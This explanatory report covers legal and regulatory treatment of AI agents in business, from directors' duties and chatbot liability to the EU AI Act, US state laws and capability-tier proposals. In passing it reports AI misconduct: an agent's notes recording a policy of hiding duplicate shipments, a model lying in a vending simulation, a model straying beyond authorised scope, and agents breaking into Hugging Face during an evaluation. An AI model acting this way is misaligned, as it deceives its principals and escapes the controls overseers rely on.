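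AI agents also leave unusually detailed evidence. An employee who decides to hide duplicate shipments may tell nobody, but Grok 4.7 wrote that policy in its notes. If someone had reported such a note to the directors and they had done nothing, the note would be a good example of a warning they consciously ignored. A log that no director has seen is weaker evidence against them, though it might raise the question of why nobody was reading it.

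English courts have a comparable rule. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 because of unauthorised trades by one employee, Nick Leeson. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), the court disqualified three of the bank's directors from running companies. It held that directors may delegate a task but must still supervise the delegate's work, and must understand the business well enough to do so. The wholesaler's directors don't have to know how a language model works, but under *Barings* they could not excuse a disaster by saying that nobody on the board knew what the system was permitted to pay.

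Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects these duties to matter less as automation advances. He reasons that owners delegate to managers because nobody can specify in advance a response to every event, so the law has to police the managers' discretion. If a machine can compute the right response, there is less discretion to police, and a manager comes to resemble a trustee who looks after property. Fagan adds that no corporation today has eliminated managerial discretion. Agents built on language models also fit his argument poorly, because they use discretion of their own, which gives directors more to supervise.

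### AI systems with a seat on the board

Several companies have announced AI directors or executives anyway. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed an algorithm named VITAL to its board. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon made an AI called Tang Yu the rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. In 2024 International Holding Company, a large company in Abu Dhabi, gave an AI called Aiden Insight the more modest role of board observer, without a vote. Fagan cites the company as an example of one experimenting with AI observers.

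Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, said in October 2025 that an AI named SKAI had joined its board with a vote. Whether that vote has legal effect depends on Kazakh law and the fund's constitution. In Delaware it would have none. If a board of five people voted three to two to close a depot and an AI "director" voted against, the company might record a tie and treat the motion as lost. Legally, the motion would have passed, because three of the five directors approved it.

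An AI without a legal vote can still have great influence. Deep Knowledge Ventures' managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, later said that the board would not make an investment unless VITAL supported it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, VITAL had real authority, in the form of a veto, without formal authority. International Holding Company's AI observer could have similar influence if directors habitually followed it, or almost none if they ignored its reports, but the announcements don't show which is the case.

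The law can also impose duties on people who don't hold the title of director. In Britain, anyone whose instructions a company's directors usually follow is a "shadow director" and owes duties to the company. An AI can't be one because it isn't a person. But if a founder who had left the board still wrote the instructions for an AI system whose recommendations the directors always followed, a court might well consider whether the founder was a shadow director.

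### Promises made to customers

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow passengers to apply after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

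In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument a "remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one page of the site against another. Moffatt, the customer, received about C$812, including interest and fees.

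The decision does not bind other courts. The claim was for negligence, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. However, the reasoning did not depend on how sophisticated the chatbot was.

Courts must also decide whose knowledge counts when software makes a contract. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's highest court, concerned trading software that sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, because the program was deterministic and could only follow his rules. That test works for the wholesaler's one-line pricing rule but works badly for a model that can detect a supplier's misplaced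 decimal point, choose to accept the price and record that choice in its notes, when nobody at the wholesaler knew of the offer. This is one of the few areas where greater capability may change the legal answer, and courts have not yet settled how.

A company also can't rely on limits that outsiders don't know about. Suppose the wholesaler's agent is allowed to spend up to £2,000 but orders £20,000 of boilers by email, and the supplier has no way to know the limit. Under ordinary legal principles, the wholesaler may well have to honour the order. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, advise companies to distinguish an agent's access to a system from its actual authority, and to back written instructions with technical controls such as permissions and approval gates. They also stress that delegating work to AI does not reduce a company's obligations.

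### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and puts its strictest duties on those it classes as high-risk. It defines high-risk uses mostly by the job a system does, and one of its annexes lists them, including recruitment, assessing people's credit and deciding who gets public benefits. The same model can therefore be high-risk in one department and not in another. The Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

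| Job given to the same model | High-risk under the EU Act? |
|---|---|
| Paying suppliers' invoices | No |
| Setting the price of a valve | No |
| Ranking applicants for a driver's job | Yes |
| Assigning shifts based on drivers' past behaviour | Yes |
| Deciding whether a self-employed builder gets credit | Probably |
| Setting life insurance premiums for individuals | Yes |

The Act exempts a listed use if the system does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. A program that sorts applications by job title could be exempt, but one that scores applicants would not be.

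Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The duties for the listed uses, including employment and credit, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, the National Law Review reports. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, they apply from 2 August 2028.

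Article 14 will then require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an employer whose system rejects applicants by itself needs stronger oversight than one whose system only ranks them.

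Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Under this article alone, a recruiter could let a system reject applicants without reviewing each rejection, if a competent person could follow what the system was doing and intervene. Oversight is easier to document than to make effective, given the evidence that people supervising a good system often miss its errors. For example, a developer can prove that a stop button works without showing that anyone will press it in time.

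### Decisions made "solely" by a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, comes closer to requiring that a person make the decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the result.

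The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies may try to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores, while the banks made the lending decisions. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In effect, the court treated the system that produced the score as having the real authority.

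Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most decisions with significant effects if they tell people, let them object and give them access to a human reviewer, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement. A manager who rejected 300 applicants in four hours would have spent 48 seconds on each on average, and the company might struggle to show that his involvement was meaningful.

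Neither version protects the wholesaler's corporate suppliers, because both concern decisions about individuals.

### American state laws

American states have mostly passed two kinds of AI law, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*. One kind covers the few developers of frontier models, and the other covers particular products and harms, such as companion chatbots and deepfakes. Laws on decisions about people do not fit this division. New York City has required yearly bias audits of some hiring tools since 2023. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and has required them to tell workers when they use it in employment decisions.

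California went further on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act". From 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer that relies "primarily" on one must have a person corroborate the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system. The Act doesn't define "primarily", which will probably lead to litigation.

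Luna, the AI manager in San Francisco, dismissed a worker for lateness. If that happened after July 2027, the law would require Andon Labs to have a person check the shift records, and a colleague who only passed on Luna's decision would not be enough. Checking the records would be quick, but the review would take much longer if Luna had dismissed someone for a poor attitude towards customers.

The Act is narrower than a 2025 bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed. *The Robots Are Here!*, also in the National Law Review, explains that the earlier bill would have covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, and would have protected contractors too. The Act does not stop a California employer from letting a system reject job applicants by itself.

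Colorado's law covers more decisions but requires less of companies before they make them. In 2024 the state passed an AI Act that would have required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess their systems every year, but it repealed the Act before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services. It covers systems whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, including by ranking or recommending, so it can apply to a system that only gives advice.

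Under the new law, a company must tell people that it uses such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, explain the part the system played. The person can then ask for human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must look at the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. These standards for review are stricter than those in most laws, but they apply only after the decision and only if the person asks for a review.

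Nobody knows when Colorado will enforce the new law. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the earlier law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that both sides requested a court order under which the attorney general won't pursue violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, or within 14 days after. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the state had not adopted them by 26 October. Companies must still comply from January, and workers can sue under existing discrimination laws. The new law also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination, so an employer can't pass that liability to its software vendor.

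The four rules require human involvement at different points, so an employer operating in several places can't satisfy them all with a single approval step.

| Rule | Decisions covered | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Listed high-risk uses | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about individuals | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies |
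| California, from July 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | Corroborate the output before the employer acts on it |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Jobs, credit, housing and other listed areas | Review an adverse decision afterwards, if asked |

### Banks, brokers and trading algorithms

Financial regulators have supervised automated decisions for longer than most other regulators, but the newest US guidance for banks does not cover generative or agentic AI. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other agencies replaced the guidance on models that banks had followed since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers testing, independent validation, monitoring and control of statistical models such as credit scores. It excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and it also excludes simple rule-based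 software.

The guidance therefore applies to moderately sophisticated systems. If a bank replaced its statistical credit model with a frontier model, the guidance would no longer cover its credit model. American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to work out how to handle agentic AI on their own. The practical difference may be small, since the new guidance is not enforceable and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Banks must also obey lending and consumer law whatever system they use. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including agents, before deciding what to do next.

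The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, has taken the opposite approach and applies its existing rules to AI agents instead of licensing them. Brokers must supervise their business whether a person or a machine does the work. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that nobody could reconstruct them. It added that general-purpose agents may lack the specialised knowledge that the industry's tasks require. It suggested that firms, to meet their existing duties, consider tracking agents' actions, restricting their access and deciding where a person should be involved.

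Trading algorithms face more concrete rules. Since 2011 the Market Access Rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required American brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes, before they reach an exchange. The SEC's first penalty under the rule, in 2013, was a $12 million fine against Knight Capital, whose limit could not stop its orders.

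The EU's rules, which have applied since 2018, list the controls in more detail. A firm must limit the price, value and number of its orders, and it must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its monitoring systems must raise an alarm within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also count how many times a strategy has run, shut the system down after a set number, and keep it off until a designated employee restarts it. It must test an algorithm before first using it and again before any substantial update.

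No such rule applies to a plumbing wholesaler, but a limit on repeated actions would have stopped the runaway valve price. If the pricing rule had shut down after five consecutive increases, the £40 valve would have reached about £49 instead of £128. The control requires no judgement from the software and works the same way for a one-line rule and a frontier model. It is less useful against harm that doesn't come from repetition, such as a single large payment to a fraudster.

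### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, guidance specifically about AI agents used in business. The framework is voluntary, but it notes that companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

It calls for a company to assess a proposed use before building anything, including how much error the task can tolerate, whether the agent can read sensitive data, whether it can change records or only view them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The company should then limit the agent's tools and autonomy accordingly. It should give each agent an identity, so that it can trace actions to the agent and to a responsible person, and require approval for costly or irreversible steps. It should also check whether human oversight works, introduce the agent gradually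 and monitor it afterwards.

The wholesaler would therefore let the system read invoices before letting it pay any, and would keep requiring approval for changes to bank details. The framework does not limit the model's general capability. Because it is voluntary and has no scores or pass marks, two careful companies could follow it and reach very different limits for the same job.

### Swapping in a more capable model

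The table shows which duties would change if the wholesaler switched to a far more capable model for paying invoices and setting prices, but kept the same tools, spending limits and approval gates. It also shows what would happen if the company used the model to screen job applicants as well, or were in a different business.

| Duty | Effect of the new model |
|---|---|
| Directors' supervision | Same duty, but the old model's record is no longer good evidence that the controls work |
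| Liability to customers and suppliers | No change |
| EU high-risk duties, for invoices and prices | None before or after |
| EU high-risk duties, if it screens applicants | Possibly a new assessment |
| Colorado's rules, if it screens applicants there | New information from the developer, and a record of the change where needed to show compliance |
| US guidance, if it were a bank replacing a statistical model | The system leaves the guidance |
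| EU trading rules, if it were a trading firm | New tests before use, with limits still required |

Most of the law treats swapping in a better model like any other change of equipment. Where legal duties do arise, they arise because the system has changed, not because the new model is better. Under Colorado's law, a developer must warn its business customers about a new version, even a much worse one, if it is likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. In the EU, a change counts as a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A deployer that makes such a change to a high-risk system takes on the developer's duties, which are considerably heavier. The wholesaler could also take on those duties by ranking applicants with a general-purpose model that nobody had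 sold for hiring.

Basing rules on use makes sense when a system has one use. A weak model that unfairly rejects job applicants does more harm than a highly capable one that proofreads catalogues, and a regulator can identify hiring more easily than it can measure intelligence. The approach is weaker for a general agent, because its use can change without anyone deciding to change it. If a company asked for lower delivery costs, the old model might only compare fuel prices, while the new one might also read the delivery notes, work out which drivers are slow and recommend giving them fewer shifts. In Dublin, that would be a use on the EU's high-risk list. In California, the new limits on automated discipline could apply if a manager disciplined a driver on the model's recommendation.

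It isn't clear how the EU Act would treat the wholesaler's agent, since the Act classifies a system largely by the purpose its developer intended, and nobody intended the agent to assess drivers. Colorado's law excludes general chatbots only if nobody has configured or intended them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit such use, but those terms don't physically prevent a chatbot from making these decisions. The wholesaler would have a simpler defence if the agent couldn't identify the drivers. Before installing the new model, the company could remove drivers' names from the delivery notes and deny the agent access to staff records.

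## Which proposals would tie permission to capability?

Rules based on use can miss a general agent that takes on a new use without anyone deciding it should. Several proposals would instead base a company's duties on what its AI system can do, how independently it acts, or how much harm it might cause. The most detailed comes from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The European Union already applies a threshold to very large models, and the leading AI developers limit access to some of their models' abilities.

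### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

FLI's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sets out a scheme that rates each system as strong or weak in three properties.

| Property | A system is strong if it | Strong | Not strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does tasks with many steps, or takes complex real-world actions, without significant human oversight | Self-driving cars, trading bots | GPT-4, image classifiers |
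| Generality | Has a wide scope, does tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones | GPT-4, MuZero | AlphaFold, self-driving cars |
| Intelligence | Matches human experts at the tasks it does best and, if it is general, across a broad range of tasks | AlphaFold, MuZero, o3 | GPT-4, Siri |

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, MuZero taught itself chess, Go and dozens of video games, and o3 is a model that OpenAI announced at the end of 2024. FLI uses "intelligence" to mean competence at tasks, so general capability combines its second and third properties.

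A system's risk tier, from RT0 to RT3, depends on how many strong properties it has. The top tier, RT4, depends only on computing power, which FLI measures in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | National authorities audit the system's safety, including by trying to make it misbehave |
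| RT2 | Strong in two | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | The national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a kill switch nobody can remove |
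| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP a second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The deployment requirements apply in every country where people can use the system. FLI compares RT2 with the rules for nuclear power. It says American regulators approve a plant only if a study puts the yearly risk of a meltdown below one in a million. The training cap for RT4 is about 48 times the estimated computing used to train GPT-4. A data centre running at the cap on use would reach the training cap in just under four months.

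RT3 requires a formal proof that the system will never resist being switched off. Such a proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification, is much harder to produce than a risk estimate. FLI describes today's neural networks as unverifiable and hopes that AI will soon write ordinary code, with proofs attached, to do the same work. Until then, RT3 amounts to a ban on any general, expert-level system that acts on its own.

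Some obstacles to proof would remain even with better mathematics. The wholesaler could ask for proof that its system never sends more than $50,000 a month to new bank accounts, but it could not get proof that the system never pays a false invoice, because that depends on what the supplier delivered.

Counting properties also puts very different systems in the same tier. In FLI's examples, MuZero is strong in both generality and intelligence, so this game-playing program belongs in RT2 with o3. Its developer would have to register it and show that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. The count also leaves out decision authority, so a trading bot gets the same tier whether it controls $500 or $500 million.

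### Aguirre's version

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, argues at greater length for these tiers in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he revised in March 2025. He wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to prevent full AGI at least until developers can show that they can control it. In the essay's eighth chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build useful systems that lack one of the three, such as a self-driving car (not general), a modest personal assistant (not highly intelligent) or an expert adviser that takes no action (not autonomous).

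The tiers in the essay's *Appendixes* resemble FLI's but differ in ways that would matter to a business. Whether an RT1 system needs a safety case depends on its risk and use. RT3 systems need a safety case with guaranteed limits on the risk of major harm, plus all four specifications FLI lists and "alignment with human values", but they don't need a formal proof. Aguirre also counts a system as strongly autonomous if someone could easily make it so, even if it currently does nothing without approval.

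He would add liability, because governments could introduce it sooner than a licensing system. Anyone who creates or operates a system strong in all three properties would face strict liability, so a victim would not need to prove carelessness. Liability would also be joint and several, so the victim could collect the full amount from any responsible party. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrongly tells suppliers that a builder is insolvent, and the builder loses $200,000 of business. The builder could recover all of it from the wholesaler, even if the fault lay in the model, and the wholesaler would have to recover the developer's share from the developer. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence.

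A system could be exempt from this regime if its developer showed that it was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used little computing power. To count as passive, it would have to stay largely unable to act alone "even under modest modification". The wholesaler's matching program would qualify as narrow, but a frontier model behind an approval gate probably would not count as passive.

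Aguirre's computing caps match FLI's. He suggests that the United States first order a halt to training above the cap, then register all training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and negotiate with China and other countries to create an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. He thinks countries could enforce a cap without monitoring ordinary computer users, because few factories can make the necessary chips and the chips can contain hardware that disables them unless permission is renewed.

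Aguirre's accounting rules could put much smaller systems above the cap. When a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, the small model's total includes the computing that went into the large one. Belcak and colleagues advised logging a large model's work and training small specialised models on it. If the wholesaler did that with a model above the cap, its tiny invoice reader could be above the cap too. The wholesaler might avoid this by having clerks correct the training examples, since Aguirre stops counting where a person has significantly changed the input.

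### Sorting systems by expected harm

In *Risk Tiers*, a group of experts convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines each tier by expected harm, which depends on how likely each harm is and how bad it would be (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025). The group mentions four possible tiers, "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", but deliberately sets no boundaries between them.

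In an example from Caputo and colleagues, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might both be unacceptable. A single cut-off in expected harm would produce those four results only if the serious harm were between 17 and 95 times as bad as the minor one. Whoever sets the cut-off has to choose that ratio, and Caputo and colleagues think governments and the public should do so instead of AI companies.

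They would classify a system repeatedly, starting with a forecast before training and continuing after release, when new tools or criminals can raise the risk. They would put borderline systems in the higher tier and leave a wider margin for error where the stakes are greater. A developer could move its system down a tier by adding safeguards. It might choose the cheapest ones that reduce the risk enough, or a regulator might require particular safeguards regardless of cost.

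Nobody can yet estimate many of these harms well. Caputo and colleagues would use written scenarios when they can't put numbers on a harm, and capability tests when scenarios don't work either. They note that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do and don't measure the harm that follows if a safeguard fails. The Oxford approach is better founded than a count of properties but much less ready for a regulator to apply.

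### Moving liability to the developer

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a briefing by a European technology think tank, uses an agent's autonomy to decide who should pay for harm it does. The briefing draws on British law on self-driving cars, which protects the person inside from liability while the car is driving itself and holds the companies behind the technology responsible for how it drives.

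Interface's five levels reflect how broad an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which outside systems it can reach. (Feng and colleagues' levels describe only the user's role.) At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it decides and acts with minimal human involvement, so the developer bears more of the liability, perhaps even when the developer is not at fault. In the briefing's summary, responsibility starts to shift at level 3, but in the main text it stays largely with the user until level 4.

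Developers would then have a reason to build approval gates, activity logs and emergency stops, because they would pay less in claims for an agent that people can control. Users would have a reason to prefer less control. Suppose that moving the wholesaler's agent from level 3 to level 5 raises the expected harm to outsiders from $1,000 to $2,000 a month, but cuts the wholesaler's share of the liability from 80% to 20%. The wholesaler's expected bill would fall from $800 to $400 a month. Interface recognises the problem and wants users to remain liable for careless choices. It also points out that cars need official authorisation before use on British roads, whereas a company can deploy an agent that no authority has examined.

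Aguirre's rule avoids that incentive, because more autonomy can never reduce what the wholesaler owes a victim. But it exposes a small firm to the full cost of a defect that only the developer could have found.

### The EU's computing threshold

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of FLI's cap. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as its test results and number of business users, and can change the threshold.

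The developer must test the model (including by attacking it), reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It doesn't need permission to train or sell the model. There are no higher tiers, so a developer that trains a model with 100 times the threshold amount of computing power has the same duties as one that barely exceeds the threshold.

### One wholesaler, five answers

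The table applies each approach to three systems the wholesaler might use. The frontier model in the last column pays routine invoices by itself and submits only unusual payments for approval.

| Approach | Matching program that pays invoices | Read-only frontier model | Frontier model that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | RT1 or RT2 | RT2 | RT3 |
| Aguirre | RT1 or RT2 | Probably RT3 | RT3 |
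| Caputo and colleagues | Low expected harm | Low expected harm | Depends on the payment cap |
| Interface | Wholesaler mostly liable | Wholesaler mostly liable | Developer shares liability |
| EU threshold | Below | Almost certainly above | Almost certainly above |

The matching program counts as strong in intelligence if it matches invoices as well as an expert clerk. It also counts as strong in autonomy if paying an invoice is as complex an action as a trading bot's purchase. That would put it in RT2, so national authorities would have to approve a risk assessment for it, even though its job is to compare three documents.

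The read-only model isn't autonomous under FLI's definition, but it probably is under Aguirre's, since the wholesaler could connect it to the bank in an afternoon. The same applies if a clerk approves every payment, because the wholesaler could drop that step even faster. FLI's definition takes the wholesaler's precautions into account, but a regulator could enforce it only by repeatedly checking every customer's settings. Under Aguirre's definition, a regulator could assess the model once, but would have to treat careful and careless customers alike.

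Only the proposal by Caputo and colleagues would take the payment cap into account. In the earlier example, an out-of-role payment with a monthly probability of 1.2% had an expected cost of $6,000 without a cap and $600 with one. If a tier boundary fell between those figures, adding the cap would move the wholesaler's system to a lower risk tier. In practice, the Oxford tiers concern disasters on a much larger scale, so either figure would probably count as acceptable. The EU threshold is the same whether the system reads invoices or pays them, and its duties fall on the developer in both cases. FLI and Aguirre would prohibit the model if its training had exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP, even if the wholesaler used it only to proofread the catalogue.

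### How developers already ration capability

The wholesaler can buy only what developers are willing to sell. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the companies' own rules for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards. Their thresholds mainly concern help with biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and the automation of AI research. OpenAI calls its lower threshold "High" and its upper one "Critical".

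In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold. A model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening its safeguards and restricting the model's cyber features, so most customers can't use all of its capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing.

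Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards that affect what customers can do with it. A capability test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, so a tier based on that result could not distinguish them.

OpenAI also withheld an entire model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, had reported in September that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If so, the obstacle was the model's behaviour, which a threshold that measured only ability would not have detected.

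The wholesaler needs a payments agent that stays within scope, but it can learn little about that from the capability thresholds, none of which concerns business judgement. GPT-6 Astra is in OpenAI's highest category for cyber ability, yet it never lied in Andon Labs' vending simulation, while GPT-6 Sol did.

The cyber threshold still matters to the wholesaler because its payment cap is software, and a model that can break into well-protected systems might be able to get round it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on isolation alone to contain a highly capable model, and it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. A wholesaler can't cut its agent off from the internet, because the agent has to reach suppliers and the bank.

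### Turning company rules into law

On 30 November 2026, the heads of both companies called for common rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They cover risk assessments, compulsory testing, independent evaluators with employee-like access, a waiting period before a new model helps build its successors, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. The last principle would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed set limits without matching safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

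The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) gives the waiting period as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic plans to start with 14 days for its own models and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The waiting period restricts only the new model's use in AI development, so it would not by itself stop the wholesaler from buying the model.

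OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor the model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI did not say who would enforce the limits.

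Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. American AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that to change after Democrats take control of Congress in January.

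### Does the risk lie in the model or its use?

Companies including Nvidia and IBM have argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, with aviation regulators handling AI in aircraft and medical regulators handling AI in hospitals. Interface agrees that capability alone doesn't determine risk. Risk also depends on where people deploy a system and how much control they keep over it. The wholesaler's frontier model is far more dangerous if it can make payments, and no one can tell by testing the model whether it has that power.

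The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation Beyond Use Case* (2024) argues that use-based rules suited a time when almost every AI system did one job. General models can be misused in many industries at once or escape control, and no single industry's regulator covers those dangers. The Center therefore wanted a central regulator whose requirements would get stricter as models become more capable.

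Each side is right about different harms. The wholesaler can prevent most false payments by setting limits, so a rule about payments makes sense. But the wholesaler can't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack a hospital. Only the developer can act before the criminal gets access, and it has to base its decision on what the model can do because it doesn't yet know who will misuse the model.

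### Thresholds that go out of date

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models examined the design of tiers in *Drawing Lines* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He warned that tiers that made sense when lawmakers agreed on them might no longer do so when the law took effect. Inflation makes tax brackets outdated in the same way, but governments can adjust those using a consumer price index, which has no equivalent for AI.

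Computing thresholds go out of date especially quickly. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take about 1.25 × 10²⁶ in three years, an eighth of FLI's cap. Bommasani added that developers can greatly change a model's behaviour with very little extra computing, for example by prompting it to reason step by step. Aguirre accepts that his caps will get harder to maintain and may have to be lowered. He defends them as a way to gain time and would let an international agency adjust them.

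FLI's other tests compare systems with human experts, a standard that changes slowly, but the systems have changed faster. In February 2025, FLI put OpenAI's newest model in RT2 because it did not yet act alone. Companies now use much stronger general models as agents, and many of these would probably be in RT3. A requirement that FLI designed for AGI would therefore apply to ordinary office software. Since nobody can supply the required proof, companies would have to withdraw the software or put people back in charge of its actions. FLI might welcome that, but a government would not if it had adopted the scheme expecting it to affect only a few laboratories.

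### Who knows enough to assign a tier?

Bommasani's most serious objection in 2023 was that governments lacked the facts to put a model in any tier. Most developers did not publish how much computing power they had used, how their models had performed in safety tests, or who was using them. He advised against relying on computing power alone because nobody had shown that it predicted a model's effect on society. He considered evaluations promising but immature.

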